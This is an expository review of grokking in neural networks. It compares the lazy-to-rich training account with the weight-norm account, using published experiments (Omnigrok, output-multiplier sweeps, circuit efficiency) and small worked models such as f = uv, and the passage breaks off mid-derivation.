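# Whether the lazy-to-rich and weight-norm explanations of grokking are one account

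## Grokking, weight norm and lazy training

Grokking is a long delay between when a neural network fits its training data and when it generalizes to data held out from training. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, which measures the network's error on the training examples. Accuracy on held-out examples usually rises together with training accuracy, and once held-out accuracy stops rising, further training seldom helps. A network that groks gets nearly every training example right while doing little better than chance on the held-out examples, stays in that state for thousands of steps or far longer, and only then starts answering the held-out examples correctly.

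Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered the effect in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on part of each of several tables of operations, such as division modulo 97, and tested it on the rest. In their best-known run, they trained on half of the division table. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy barely moved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, helped generalization more than the other training techniques they compared. With it, the network needed less than half as much data as with most of the alternatives. But they switched it off for the million-step run to show how late generalization can begin.

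One explanation of the delay is that the weights are too large when the network first fits the data, and the network generalizes once they have shrunk. Another is that the network first fits the data with the more or less random features (internal quantities computed from the input) it began with, and generalizes once it has learned better ones. Researchers have presented these explanations as rivals, as complements, and as a general account and its special case.

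### A typical run on modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a run that many later papers treat as the standard case. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and held out the rest. Each training step used all the training pairs.

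The network had memorized its training pairs by about step 1,400. Its loss on the other pairs stayed high until about step 9,400, then dropped suddenly, and the change was complete by step 14,000. The researchers also worked out how the finished network computes its answers. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and reads the answer off the total, using only five frequencies of rotation. They then looked for this method in earlier snapshots of the network and found it taking shape between steps 1,400 and 9,400, while both accuracy curves were flat. The sum of the squared weights fell gradually over the same stretch, then sharply during the final change. Because the weights shrank slowly while the network was slowly building new features, either explanation fits this run.

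### Weight norm and weight decay

The weight norm is the length of the vector of all the weights, or the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate (which sets the step size) and λ is the strength of the decay. Nanda and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so the decay shrank every weight by 0.1% per step. Decay alone would make the norm fall exponentially, to about 37% of its starting value in 1,000 steps. But smaller weights usually fit the data worse, and the gradient of the loss, which training uses to reduce error, then pushes them back up.

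In simple gradient descent, weight decay has the same effect as adding λ/2 times the squared norm of the weights to the loss, which is how theoretical papers mostly write it.

### Lazy and rich training

Write f(w, x) for the output of a network with weights w on input x, and w₀ for the initial weights. As long as the weights have not moved far, the output is close to its linear approximation:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

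The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) measures how strongly the output on x responds to each weight. The approximation keeps these responses fixed and uses them as features. The model can still be a complicated function of x, but training it amounts to linear regression on features that have not been fitted to the task.

Any network stays close to its linear approximation for the first few steps of training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, used the term lazy training for the less expected case in which the network stays close to that approximation until training stops. In lazy training, the output changes enough to fit the data, while its gradient with respect to the weights stays nearly constant. In rich training, or feature learning, the gradient changes substantially, and so do the network's internal features. The difference is one of degree, since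 every network of finite size changes its features a little. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, for example, measure feature learning by how much the correlations between a layer's outputs on different inputs change over an interval of training, and by how many units switch between active and inactive.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), introduced by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, is a standard tool for telling the two regimes apart. For each pair of inputs, it is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights, K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′). A large entry means that a weight update which raises the output on x′ also raises it on x, so the kernel describes how training on one example affects the outputs on others. Jacot and colleagues proved that the NTK stays constant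 during training as the layers become infinitely wide. In a network of finite width it can change, and the amount of change is a natural measure of how far training is from lazy.

Lazy training need not lead to memorizing. It does harm only when the network's initial features suit the task badly. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) gives a clean case of such harm. Suppose the right answer depends on only r of d inputs, with r much smaller than d. A simple network trained richly needs a number of examples that grows like r log d, while the same network trained lazily needs a number proportional to d. With an amount of data between those two, both versions fit the training set perfectly, but only the rich one generalizes. However, *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2020)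 reports that plain fully connected networks classifying images generally did better when trained lazily, while convolutional networks did better when they learned features.

### Why large weights make training lazy

The smallest network that shows the effect has two weights, u and v, and computes f = uv. It is the one-input case of a network that Woodworth and colleagues analyze. In this example, both weights start at s, so the output starts at s², and fitting the training data requires raising it by 1.

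The gradient of uv is (v, u), which starts at (s, s). If both weights grow by a small amount δ, the output grows by about 2sδ, so raising the output by 1 requires a δ of about 1/(2s). This is a relative change in the weights of about 1/(2s²), which is 50% at s = 1 and 0.5% at s = 10. (The exact figure at s = 1 is 41%, because a change this large already breaks the linear approximation.) The gradient is made of the weights, so it changes in the same proportion. Training with large weights is therefore lazy, because the network can reach the required output with almost no change in its gradient. The general criterion of Chizat and colleagues for squared error gives the same number. It multiplies the remaining error by the curvature of the network's output and divides by the squared length of the gradient, and training is lazy if the result is far below 1. For f = uv, the error is 1, the curvature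 is 1 and the squared length of the gradient is 2s², so the result is 1/(2s²).

Multiplying the network's output by a constant α, so that f = αuv, gives the same result with the weights left at s = 1. A small change in the weights then has α times the effect on the output, and the required relative change is 1/(2αs²).

| Starting weights | Output multiplier | Weight norm | Relative change needed in the weights | Resulting growth of the NTK |
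|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = v = 1 | 1 | 1.4 | about 50% | 100% |
| u = v = 10 | 1 | 14.1 | about 0.5% | 1% |
| u = v = 1 | 100 | 1.4 | about 0.5% | 1% |

The calculation holds the initial error at 1, so with s = 10 the output starts at 100 and the target is 101. If the target were 1 instead, both weights would have to shrink by 90%, and training would not be lazy. Large weights guarantee lazy training only if the initial output stays moderate, a condition that Chizat and colleagues state explicitly. Experimenters often meet this condition by subtracting the network's initial output from its output or by setting the last layer to zero at the start.

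The model uv is also the simplest interesting example of a homogeneous network, meaning that multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c to the power L. For uv, L is 2. Networks built from linear layers and rectified linear units (which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero) are homogeneous if they have no bias terms, the constants that many networks add at each unit. Chizat and colleagues and Woodworth and colleagues both point out that enlarging the initial weights of a homogeneous network has the same effect on training as multiplying its output by a constant, apart from the speed.

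In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) observe that homogeneity also prevents large weights from giving a network more complex classifiers than small weights do. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies every output score by the same positive number, so the highest score stays the highest and every classification stays the same. Any classifier available at one norm is therefore available at every other. If the norm affects generalization in these networks, it must do so through its effect on the course of training.

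### The two accounts

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, gave the weight-norm account its best-known form. They consider the best fit to the training data that a network can reach at each weight norm. The training loss of these fits is high for small norms and close to zero for all norms above some value, while the test loss is lowest in a band around a value w_c and rises on both sides. A network that starts well above w_c therefore finds a nearby solution that fits the training data but generalizes badly. Generalization is delayed because the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes there, leaving weight decay to slowly reduce the norm to about w_c. If decay acts alone after the fit, the delay is about ln(‖w₀‖/w_c)/(ηλ) steps, where w₀ is the initial weights, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay, so halving λ doubles the delay and larger initial weights lengthen it. On this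 account, networks that start with small weights should not grok, and a network that starts too large should never generalize unless weight decay or some hidden influence of the training method shrinks its weights.

The assumption that decay acts alone is strong. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measured norm changes in 20 grokking configurations. In all 14 runs with a real delay, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization, with a median ratio of 0.42. At the settings of Nanda and colleagues, unopposed decay would shrink the norm by that ratio in under 900 steps, but the delay in their network was about 8,000 steps. The comparison is rough because it combines two sets of experiments, but it suggests that the loss was counteracting decay for most of the delay.

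Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed the lazy-to-rich account in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They argue that generalization is delayed because the network begins in the lazy regime with features that suit the task badly. It first fits the training data as well as it can with those features, but generalizes poorly. Meanwhile the features slowly change, and the network generalizes once they have changed enough to capture the pattern. Grokking also requires enough data for a network with good features to generalize, but not so much that training and test loss fall together from the start. On this account, anything that makes a network lazier should lengthen the delay, including an output multiplier that leaves the weights unchanged. A network whose initial features already suit the task should show no delay, and an infinitely lazy network should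 never generalize. Grokking does not require weight decay, and the weight norm may fall, stay level or rise.

Both accounts therefore imply that larger initial weights mean a longer delay, so an experiment that only enlarges those weights cannot distinguish the accounts. The observation that the norm falls before generalization cannot distinguish them either. Lyle and colleagues ask whether the smaller norm made the better solution possible, or whether finding a better solution allowed weight decay to shrink the weights without harming accuracy. The accounts differ on runs in which the norm rises during grokking. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites two reports of such runs as evidence that a falling norm is neither necessary for grokking nor a reliable sign of it.

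### Four readings of "one account"

Kumar and colleagues hold that their account subsumes the earlier work on weight norm. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) instead proposes that the lazy-to-rich transition determines whether a network groks, and the distance between two norms determines how long it takes. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) describe a literature split between those who find a critical norm and those who deny that the norm is the variable that matters. The question is hard to settle partly because "the two explanations are one" can mean at least four things, and more than one could be true, each for a different kind of network.

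(a) Norm and laziness are different quantities. The model uv at s = 1 has the same norm with and without a multiplier of 100, but the two versions differ in laziness. In a homogeneous network with a fixed architecture, a fixed output multiplier and an initial output of zero, scaling the initial weights up or down does set how lazy training will be, but only at the start. Lyu and colleagues proved that under weight decay the norm of a homogeneous network can fall by a large factor while the network goes on behaving as a fixed-feature model, so a falling norm does not by itself show that laziness is ending.

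(b) The norm matters only because it sets laziness. Kumar and colleagues hold this view, and treat the norm as one of several things that control laziness, alongside the width of the network, the scale of the labels and the output multiplier. The view gains support if changing laziness at a fixed norm moves the delay just as changing the norm does. Cases where the norm changes the delay and laziness cannot be the reason would count against it. Such cases might be found in models whose features never change, such as linear regression, where *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) did find grokking. If the norm governs the delay there, it does so independently of laziness. The norm might also act through the effective learning rate, which is the size of an update relative to the size of the weights it changes. Adam, the training method in most grokking experiments,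 takes steps of roughly constant size whatever the size of the gradient, so a network with weights ten times larger changes ten times more slowly in relative terms. Lyle and colleagues argue that the effective learning rate, and not the norm on its own, is responsible for grokking.

(c) Weight decay drives norm reduction and feature learning together, as separate effects. Feature learning would then cause generalization, and the fall in the norm would only accompany it. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) offers a mechanism for the feature learning, in which decay prevents the network from fitting its training data exactly and the remaining error keeps reshaping the features. This reading would also explain why, in the study of 14 delayed runs, networks whose norm fell faster grokked sooner, while the norm at memorization did not predict the time of grokking.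 Grokking also occurs without weight decay, which counts against (c) as a general explanation. Where decay is present, it would count against (c) if changing the norm shifted the time of generalization while the effect of decay on the features stayed intact. That experiment is hard to do cleanly because decay applied equally to all weights only shortens the weight vector, so rescaling the weights to a fixed norm after every step cancels the decay almost exactly.

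(d) They are different causes that produce similar curves. A late rise in held-out accuracy shows only that something slow happened after the fit, and its timing may not reveal what. A delay inversely proportional to ηλ suggests a shrinking norm, but Pracher and colleagues derive the same proportionality from feature learning, and they cite proofs of it for linear models with fixed features. The best evidence for (d) would be two cases of late generalization, one where the features cannot change and one where the norm never falls. A single quantity that predicted the delay in both cases would count against (d).

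## Enlarging the initial weights: the Omnigrok experiments

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues made networks grok on images, film reviews and molecules by enlarging the initial weights, and nearly removed grokking from modular addition by keeping the weights small. Both results follow from their account of how training and test loss depend on the weight norm.

### Loss at a fixed norm

Liu and colleagues held the norm of the weights fixed by rescaling them after every training step, trained their direction until it converged, and recorded the training and test losses at that point. Repeating this for many norms gave two curves, the reduced training loss and the reduced test loss. Plotted against the norm, the training curve resembles an L, and the test curve resembles a U with its lowest point near w_c. Above w_c a network can fit the training data and still fail on the test data, whereas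 well below w_c both losses are high.

The good range of norms takes its name from *The Goldilocks zone* (Fort and Scherlis, 2018), which instead defines the zone by the curvature of the loss at random, untrained points. Fort and Scherlis found a shell of norms in which the loss curves upward in almost every random direction. Standard initialization places networks inside that shell. When Fort and Scherlis confined training to a random low-dimensional sphere, accuracy was good only if the radius was close to that of a standard initialization. But their curvature measure did not correlate with accuracy. They read it as a sign of a good place to start training rather than a good place to finish, though they conjectured that the zone also contains many good end points. The evidence that fully trained networks generalize best in one band of norms comes mostly from the curves in *Omnigrok*.

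Those curves depend on the training method. Liu and colleagues treat the weights that training converges to at each norm as the best fit for that norm. Above w_c, many weight directions fit the training data almost perfectly, but their test performance can differ widely. The right-hand arm of the U therefore depends on which of these fits the optimizer finds.

### The delay formula and its first test

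The formula for the delay assumes that weight decay acts alone once the network has fitted its training data. If w₀ is the initial norm, the norm after t steps is then about w₀e^(−ηλt), and it reaches w_c when

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ)

Liu and colleagues write γ for the weight decay and measure time in units that absorb the learning rate, so the delay is t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ. For a network that starts at twice w_c and trains with a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.03 gives a delay of 0.693/(0.0003 × 0.03), or about 77,000 steps. A decay of 1 gives about 2,300 steps. The starting norm matters much less than the decay because it enters through a logarithm. Starting at four times w_c instead of twice doubles the delay.

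These numbers match the settings of Liu and colleagues' first experiment, in which a "student" network learned to imitate a "teacher" network with random weights. Both had five inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and five outputs, and both used the tanh function, which keeps each unit's value between −1 and 1. Liu and colleagues trained the student on 100 examples for 100,000 steps and tested it on 100 others, counting an answer as correct if its error was below 0.01. The reduced test loss was lowest at an initialization scale of about 1. They had drawn the teacher's weights at the same scale, so it is unsurprising that the best student had about the same norm as the teacher.

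| Weight decay | Delay from the formula, scale 2 | Result, scale 2 | Result, scale 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | no generalization | fast generalization |
| 0.03 | about 77,000 steps | late generalization | fast generalization |
| 1 | about 2,300 steps | faster generalization | fast generalization |

In a finer sweep at scale 2, weight decay did not affect the number of steps to 95% training accuracy, but the number of steps to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the decay. The experiment's results all fit the account, though a run of 100,000 steps cannot show that a network without decay would never generalize.

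The inverse relation also held for a transformer on modular addition, over roughly two orders of magnitude of weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports a stricter check, also on a modular task, with ten runs at each of eight decay strengths. All the runs grokked at decays from 0.1 to 1, after an average of 12,700 steps at 0.1 and 2,100 at 1. If a formula of this type explained the whole delay, the delay times the decay, divided by the logarithm of the measured fall in the norm, would be constant. This value fell from 625 to 434 as the decay rose tenfold, which is fairly good agreement. No runs grokked at 0.01 or below, which fits the account because the norm had hardly fallen in those runs.

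The value of w_c is less stable than the formula suggests. Truong and colleagues recorded the norm at which freely trained networks generalized on modular addition. It varied by only 1–2% when they changed the share of the data used for training, but it fell from about 63 to 55 to 49 as weight decay rose from 0.3 to 1 to 3. If the critical norm depended only on the task and the network, it would not change with weight decay. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* therefore defines the threshold in relative terms, conjecturing that networks generalize once the norm falls to 0.3–0.5 times its value at memorization.

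### Images, reviews and molecules

A network with initial weights of ordinary size does not grok on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Liu and colleagues made one grok by cutting the training set to 1,000 images and multiplying the initial weights by a constant. The network had three layers, a width of 200 and rectified linear units, and it trained on squared error. It fitted the 1,000 images quickly, but its test accuracy improved much later. According to their curves, both changes were necessary. With more images, the network generalizes well over a wider range of weight norms, and a network with enlarged weights may already lie inside that range.

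The formula fit less well here than on modular addition. At an initialization scale of 9, the delay was inversely proportional to the weight decay only for decays between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay, the network generalized sooner than the formula predicts, and Liu and colleagues suggest that some implicit regularization helped. Implicit regularization is the tendency of a training method to favour certain solutions without an explicit penalty on the weights.

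Grokking was harder to produce with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which rewards the network for giving high probability to the right answer. Networks generalize over a wider range of weight norms with this loss than with squared error. Liu and colleagues needed an initialization scale of 100 and a training set of 200 images. Test accuracy rose early to 30–40%, stayed there for a long time, and then reached about 75%. They still call this grokking, though the effect is milder than on modular addition because the plateau is well above the 10% expected from random guessing.

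Omnigrok also trained a network on 1,000 IMDb film reviews, with an initialization scale of 6 and a weight decay of 1. The network fitted the reviews within 100 steps and began to generalize at around step 1,000. A network with the standard scale and no weight decay generalized early. Because this comparison changes both the scale and the decay, it is weaker evidence about the weight norm than the teacher-student runs.

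In the molecule experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a graph network, which passes information between the atoms of a molecule, to predict a physical property of molecules in the QM9 database. With 200 training molecules and initial weights three times the standard size, test loss dropped sharply at around 10,000 steps, a delay that did not occur at the standard scale. Neither run used weight decay, so the formula gives an infinite delay for the enlarged network, even though its test loss did drop. Liu and colleagues concluded that implicit regularization must have taken the place of weight decay. That may be right, but they inferred it from the late drop itself. A measured fall in the norm before step 10,000 would support it independently, and a rise would be hard to reconcile with the weight-norm account.

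### Why modular addition groks at the standard scale

Transformers grok on modular addition without enlarged weights, so the weight-norm account has to explain why standard weights are too large for this task. Liu and colleagues propose that w_c depends on how the network represents the numbers internally. To add numbers modulo p, the later layers have to learn roughly p² separate cases if the representation is random but only roughly p if it is orderly, and smaller weights are enough for the orderly case. A norm that suits the random representation at the start of training is then too large for the orderly one at the end.

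They worked this out in a toy model of ordinary addition. Each number has an internal code, which can be orderly (its position on a line), random, or a mixture of the two, and they call the random share of the mixture its messiness. Training loss depended only weakly on messiness, while test loss depended on it strongly. In a typical run, the model first fits the data with messy codes and a large norm. Weight decay shrinks the norm until the training loss begins to rise. From then on the loss resists further shrinking, but it also favours tidier codes, which permit a good fit at a smaller norm. The model therefore slides along the edge of the well-fitted region until it reaches the orderly solution. The total delay is

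t = (L + h tan θ)/(ηλ)

where L is the distance to cover in the logarithm of the norm, h is the amount of messiness to remove, and θ is the angle between the edge and the norm axis. More training data makes this angle smaller, which shortens the delay.

In this toy model, the norm and the representation both help cause generalization. Weight decay lowers the norm, the falling norm penalizes messy codes, and tidier codes let the model generalize. Liu and colleagues call this path a thought experiment, since it assumes that the codes move in a straight line from random to orderly and that the direction of the remaining weights adjusts at once. Still, to explain the original case of grokking, they had to add feature learning to the weight-norm account. Their explanation of why MNIST does not grok at the standard scale is also close to the lazy-to-rich one. The raw images are already a good enough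 representation, so the network can do well on the test without learning a better one.

Omnigrok supports the weight-norm explanation with an experiment on the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Under normal training, the model's weight norm rose, peaked while the model was overfitting, and dropped below its initial value as the model generalized. When the weights were instead started at 0.8 times the standard norm and held there by rescaling, training and test accuracy rose almost together, and grokking nearly disappeared.

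This is *Omnigrok*'s most direct intervention on the norm during training. It both starts the network at a smaller norm and keeps the norm from growing later, so it does not show which change removed the delay. It also does not show that a larger norm prevents generalization, and Truong and colleagues later found that networks grok at whatever norm they are held at, though the norm affects how long they take.

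### The objection from homogeneity

Lyu and colleagues pointed out that nobody had explained why a narrow band of good norms should exist. They objected that multiplying all the weights of a homogeneous network by the same positive number doesn't change which answer it chooses. Doubling the weights of such a network with three layers, for example, multiplies every score by eight, so scores of 2 and 0.5 for two possible answers become 16 and 4. A classifier that generalizes at w_c therefore has a counterpart at ten times w_c that makes the same predictions, so a limit on what the network can express cannot explain the U-shaped curve.

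Squared error complicates this because it requires the outputs to have the right size as well as the right order. If the right output is 1, the doubled network gives 8 and has a large loss. But in a network of rectified linear units, one can multiply the weights of one layer by a constant and divide those of the next layer by it without changing any output. This can increase the norm without limit, so every function available at one norm is also available at every larger one. In particular, a network that generalizes at w_c has an equivalent at every larger norm. Liu and colleagues use a similar argument to show that the training curve cannot rise with the norm, because adding useless weights increases a network's norm without changing its outputs. A limit on what the network can express might therefore explain the left-hand arm of the U, but not the right-hand arm, where grokking happens.

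A theorem in *Regularization Matters* (2018) supports this conclusion for cross-entropy. It concerns the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one, corrected for the size of the weights. A large margin usually goes with good generalization. In homogeneous models, the margin of the solution with the lowest total loss approaches the largest possible value as the penalty on the weights goes to zero. Weak regularization, which permits large weights, therefore does not rule out good solutions. Networks with large weights generalize badly because training stops or stalls before reaching them.

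The objection applies to whole training runs as well as single classifiers. Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe (2024), in *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization*, multiplied the initial weights of a homogeneous network with L layers by α, and divided its output scores by α to the power L before turning them into probabilities. This makes the gradient α times smaller and the weights α times larger, so a learning rate α² times larger gives the same relative change at every step. With these corrections, the enlarged network follows exactly the same path as the original. Enlarging the weights without them changes both the size of the scores and the relative size of the steps, and either change could cause the delay. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) attributes most of the effect under cross-entropy to the size of the scores, which explained 97% of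 the variation in delay across a grid of norms and score scalings.

### What the account can reply

The weight-norm explanation could be that, among the many weight settings that fit the training data, a pull towards small norm selects one that generalizes. This does not require the norm to limit what a network can express. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved that, under fairly general conditions, training with very weak weight decay has two phases. The weights first follow nearly the path they would take without decay, and settle where the gradient of the loss is zero. After a time of order 1/λ, where λ is the decay strength, they begin to drift among such points, lowering the norm.

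*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates the drift with a model that has three weights and learns to add three numbers from a single example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit the example. The weights (4, 0, −1) fit it, but they give 1 as the sum of 1, 2 and 3. Their norm is about 4.1. The weights (1, 1, 1) have the smallest norm of any perfect fit, about 1.7, and add any three numbers correctly. Weight decay moves the model from the bad fit to the good one, or very close to it, while the training loss stays near zero.

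This reply means dropping the idea of a special band of norms. It also does not explain why the smallest-norm solution that fits the training data should generalize, and whether it does depends on the task. Lyu and colleagues, whose theorem covers homogeneous networks with large initial weights, also constructed a task on which a network first generalizes and then stops generalizing late in training.

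In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) suggest why small weights favour generalization. They suppose that a network contains two kinds of circuit, or mechanisms that turn inputs into output scores (logits). One memorizes the training examples, and the other computes answers by a general method. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits with the same weight norm. Cross-entropy rewards larger logits on the training data, while weight decay penalizes the weights that produce them, so training gradually moves weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one. Grokking follows if the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The homogeneity objection does not apply to this explanation, because multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the logits of both circuits by the same factor, so their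 order of efficiency stays the same.

In this theory, a memorizing circuit has to store each new example, so it needs larger weights to produce the same logits as the training set grows. A generalizing circuit needs no change for a new example it already gets right. Generalization should therefore require smaller weights than memorization only above some critical training set size.

Varma and colleagues tested this on a transformer that added numbers modulo 113. They trained networks on random labels to obtain memorizing circuits, and found that these needed a larger norm to produce the same logits when there was more data. Networks that generalized needed the same norm regardless of the amount of data. The theory also implies that a network that has generalized should stop generalizing if it keeps training on too little data. To test this, they trained networks on the full addition table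 until they generalized perfectly, then continued training on a small part of it. Below a critical dataset size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The critical size did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Near it, they expected that some networks might settle on a mixture of memorizing and generalizing circuits, and at least 6 of 200 runs did so, one of them at 83% test accuracy.

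Ungrokking is good evidence that the final state of networks trained with weight decay depends on a preference between solutions, not just on a slow start. A formula for the delay caused by overly large initial weights does not predict ungrokking. The lazy-to-rich account doesn't predict it in any obvious way either, since these networks already had features that suited the task. But circuit efficiency alone does not explain the delay, because Varma and colleagues have to assume that the generalizing circuit is slow to learn. They think large initial weights slow it in the MNIST experiments of *Omnigrok* and something else slows it in modular addition, and they list the cause as an open question. Lazy training is a possible cause. Kumar and colleagues identify the memorizing and generalizing circuits with the lazy and rich phases of training, but they reject efficiency as the reason networks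 move from the lazy phase to the rich one.

### Predictions that could refute the account

The teacher-student run without weight decay fits the prediction that networks with large initial weights never generalize without regularization. The QM9 run fits it only if implicit regularization shrank the weights. This explanation is testable if implicit regularization means a falling weight norm. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular addition and subtraction without weight decay while their norm kept rising, so shrinking weights cannot explain those results. Varma and colleagues concede that grokking without weight decay shows their own explanation to be incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent also favors efficient circuits for some other reason, which adds to the effect of weight decay.

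The prediction that networks with small initial weights generalize quickly is harder to test, because "small" means below w_c, and Liu and colleagues attribute grokking at the standard scale to a fall in w_c during training. A fair test would establish w_c independently of the run it is meant to explain. Some published objections do not do this. *Deep Grokking* (2024) compares two networks of the same depth that generalized very differently although their norms followed nearly the same course, but their training sets differed in size, and the good range of norms in *Omnigrok* widens with the amount of data. Golechha's *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks* (2024) is more of a problem for the account. Golechha found generalization on MNIST and IMDb, two of the datasets in *Omnigrok*, at norms far outside the range Liu and colleagues had proposed.

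## Changing how lazily a network learns without changing its weight norm

Kumar and colleagues tested whether laziness alone can change the delay by multiplying a network's output by a constant α. A larger α makes training lazier but leaves the starting weights unchanged. They tried this on three tasks that earlier papers had used to study grokking.

### The multiplier experiments

On MNIST, they used the same enlarged initial weights that Liu and colleagues had used to make a network grok. The delay shrank gradually as they lowered α and was gone at α = 0.0001. In the teacher-student task, where Liu and colleagues had produced grokking by doubling the student's weights, a smaller α removed grokking and a larger α strengthened it. For modular addition, they used the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which groks with ordinary initial weights. It trains on cross-entropy with AdamW, a version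 of Adam that shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. The delay again grew with α, and at α = 0.15 the test curves were hard to tell apart from the training curves.

Within each sweep, every run started with the same weight norm, but the delay before generalization varied. So the initial weight norm cannot by itself determine how long a given network takes to generalize.

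The teacher-student result is the weakest of the three. The task is a regression, so accuracy depends on a cut-off, and Kumar and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it came within 0.001 of the teacher's. In an appendix, they show that the same run seems to grok at some cut-offs and not at others, while its training and test losses fall together throughout. They call the grokking in this task a mirage. The criticism also applies to *Omnigrok*, where the teacher-student runs fitted the weight-norm account especially well.

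### Removing the initial output and adjusting the learning rate

To keep the multiplier from magnifying the random output of the untrained network, Kumar and colleagues trained

f̃(w, x) = α[f(w, x) − f(w₀, x)]

which is zero at the start for every α. Geiger and colleagues trained image classifiers in the same form. Without the subtraction, their training did not converge when α was very large, but for α around 1 or below the subtraction made no difference. The runs in which a small α removes grokking should therefore depend little on it.

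The subtracted term stays frozen during training, so if weight decay shrinks the weights of a homogeneous network towards zero, the output tends to −αf(w₀, x), which is a random function. To answer held-out examples correctly, the trained network has to keep reproducing its initial output so that the two terms cancel. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, avoid this in their two-layer networks by creating hidden units in pairs with equal incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, which makes the initial output exactly zero and leaves nothing to subtract.

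A multiplier also speeds up training. In gradient descent on squared error, it scales the gradient with respect to the weights by α, so each step moves the weights α times as far. It also scales the effect of that movement on the output by α, so the output changes α² times as fast. Kumar and colleagues compensated by dividing the learning rate by α². Networks with different α then begin to fit the data at the same speed, but those with a larger α do so with smaller changes to their weights. Chizat and colleagues proved that over a fixed training time, the distance the weights travel falls like 1/α, and the gap between the weights and those of the linear approximation falls like 1/α².

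### How weight size and output scale combine

Kumar and colleagues also compared the multiplier with the initialization scale, which they call σ. They trained a two-layer network to learn a quadratic polynomial, varying α in some runs and σ in others, and the loss curves changed in the same way. The relative change in the weights, ‖w − w₀‖/‖w₀‖, and the final test loss both depended on the two settings through the product σ²α. Doubling the initial weights and dividing the multiplier by four left the amount of feature learning about the same.

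The two-weight model f = uv shows where this product comes from. Let both weights start at s, let the output be α(uv − s²), and let the target be 1. Gradient descent keeps the two weights equal, so training ends when u² = s² + 1/α. Each weight has then grown by the fraction

√(1 + 1/(αs²)) − 1

which depends on s and α only through αs².

| Starting weights | Output multiplier α | Weight norm | αs² | Relative change in the weights | NTK at the start |
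|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = v = 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 41% | 2 |
| u = v = 1 | 16 | 1.4 | 16 | 3.1% | 512 |
| u = v = 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 16 | 3.1% | 128 |
| u = v = 4 | 1 | 5.7 | 16 | 3.1% | 32 |

The three settings with αs² = 16 are equally lazy, although their norms differ by up to a factor of four. Their training differs only in speed, because the NTK determines how fast the output changes at a given learning rate. The match is approximate in Kumar and colleagues' network, perhaps because each hidden unit's response in their polynomial task is the sum of a linear and a quadratic term, so the network is not quite homogeneous.

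Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, bring the size of the target into the same quantity. They solve a linear network whose output is the sum of many products aᵢbᵢ, multiplied by a constant. In the notation used here, its laziness depends on the ratio

α‖w‖²/(2S)

where S is the size of the target. Suppose each pair starts with weights of equal size and the pairs cancel, so that the initial output is zero. Training then enlarges the products that have the same sign as the target by some factor, and shrinks the others by the same factor. The factor is about 2.4 if the ratio is 1 and about 1.06 if it is 16. In the second case every product changes a little and none comes to dominate, which is lazy training. Nam and colleagues read the multiplier sweeps as reductions of this ratio, and they regard grokking as what happens when a network starts with the ratio too high.

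The numerator is half the squared weight norm times the multiplier. So in this model, a weight norm sets laziness, once it is corrected for its effect on the output and compared with the target. This makes it less clear that the multiplier experiments count against norm-based explanations in general.

### An output multiplier is equivalent to larger weights

For homogeneous networks, a multiplier exactly matches the effect of larger weights throughout training, even with weight decay.

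Take a network with f(cw) = c^L f(w), and train αf(w) by gradient descent with learning rate η and decay λ. Define enlarged weights v = α^(1/L) w. By homogeneity f(v) = αf(w), so an ordinary network with weights v and no multiplier gives the same outputs and has the same loss ℓ. By the chain rule, the gradient of ℓ with respect to w is α^(1/L) times its gradient with respect to v. A training step for w is therefore

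w → (1 − ηλ)w − η α^(1/L) ∇ᵥℓ

and multiplying both sides by α^(1/L) gives

v → (1 − ηλ)v − η α^(2/L) ∇ᵥℓ

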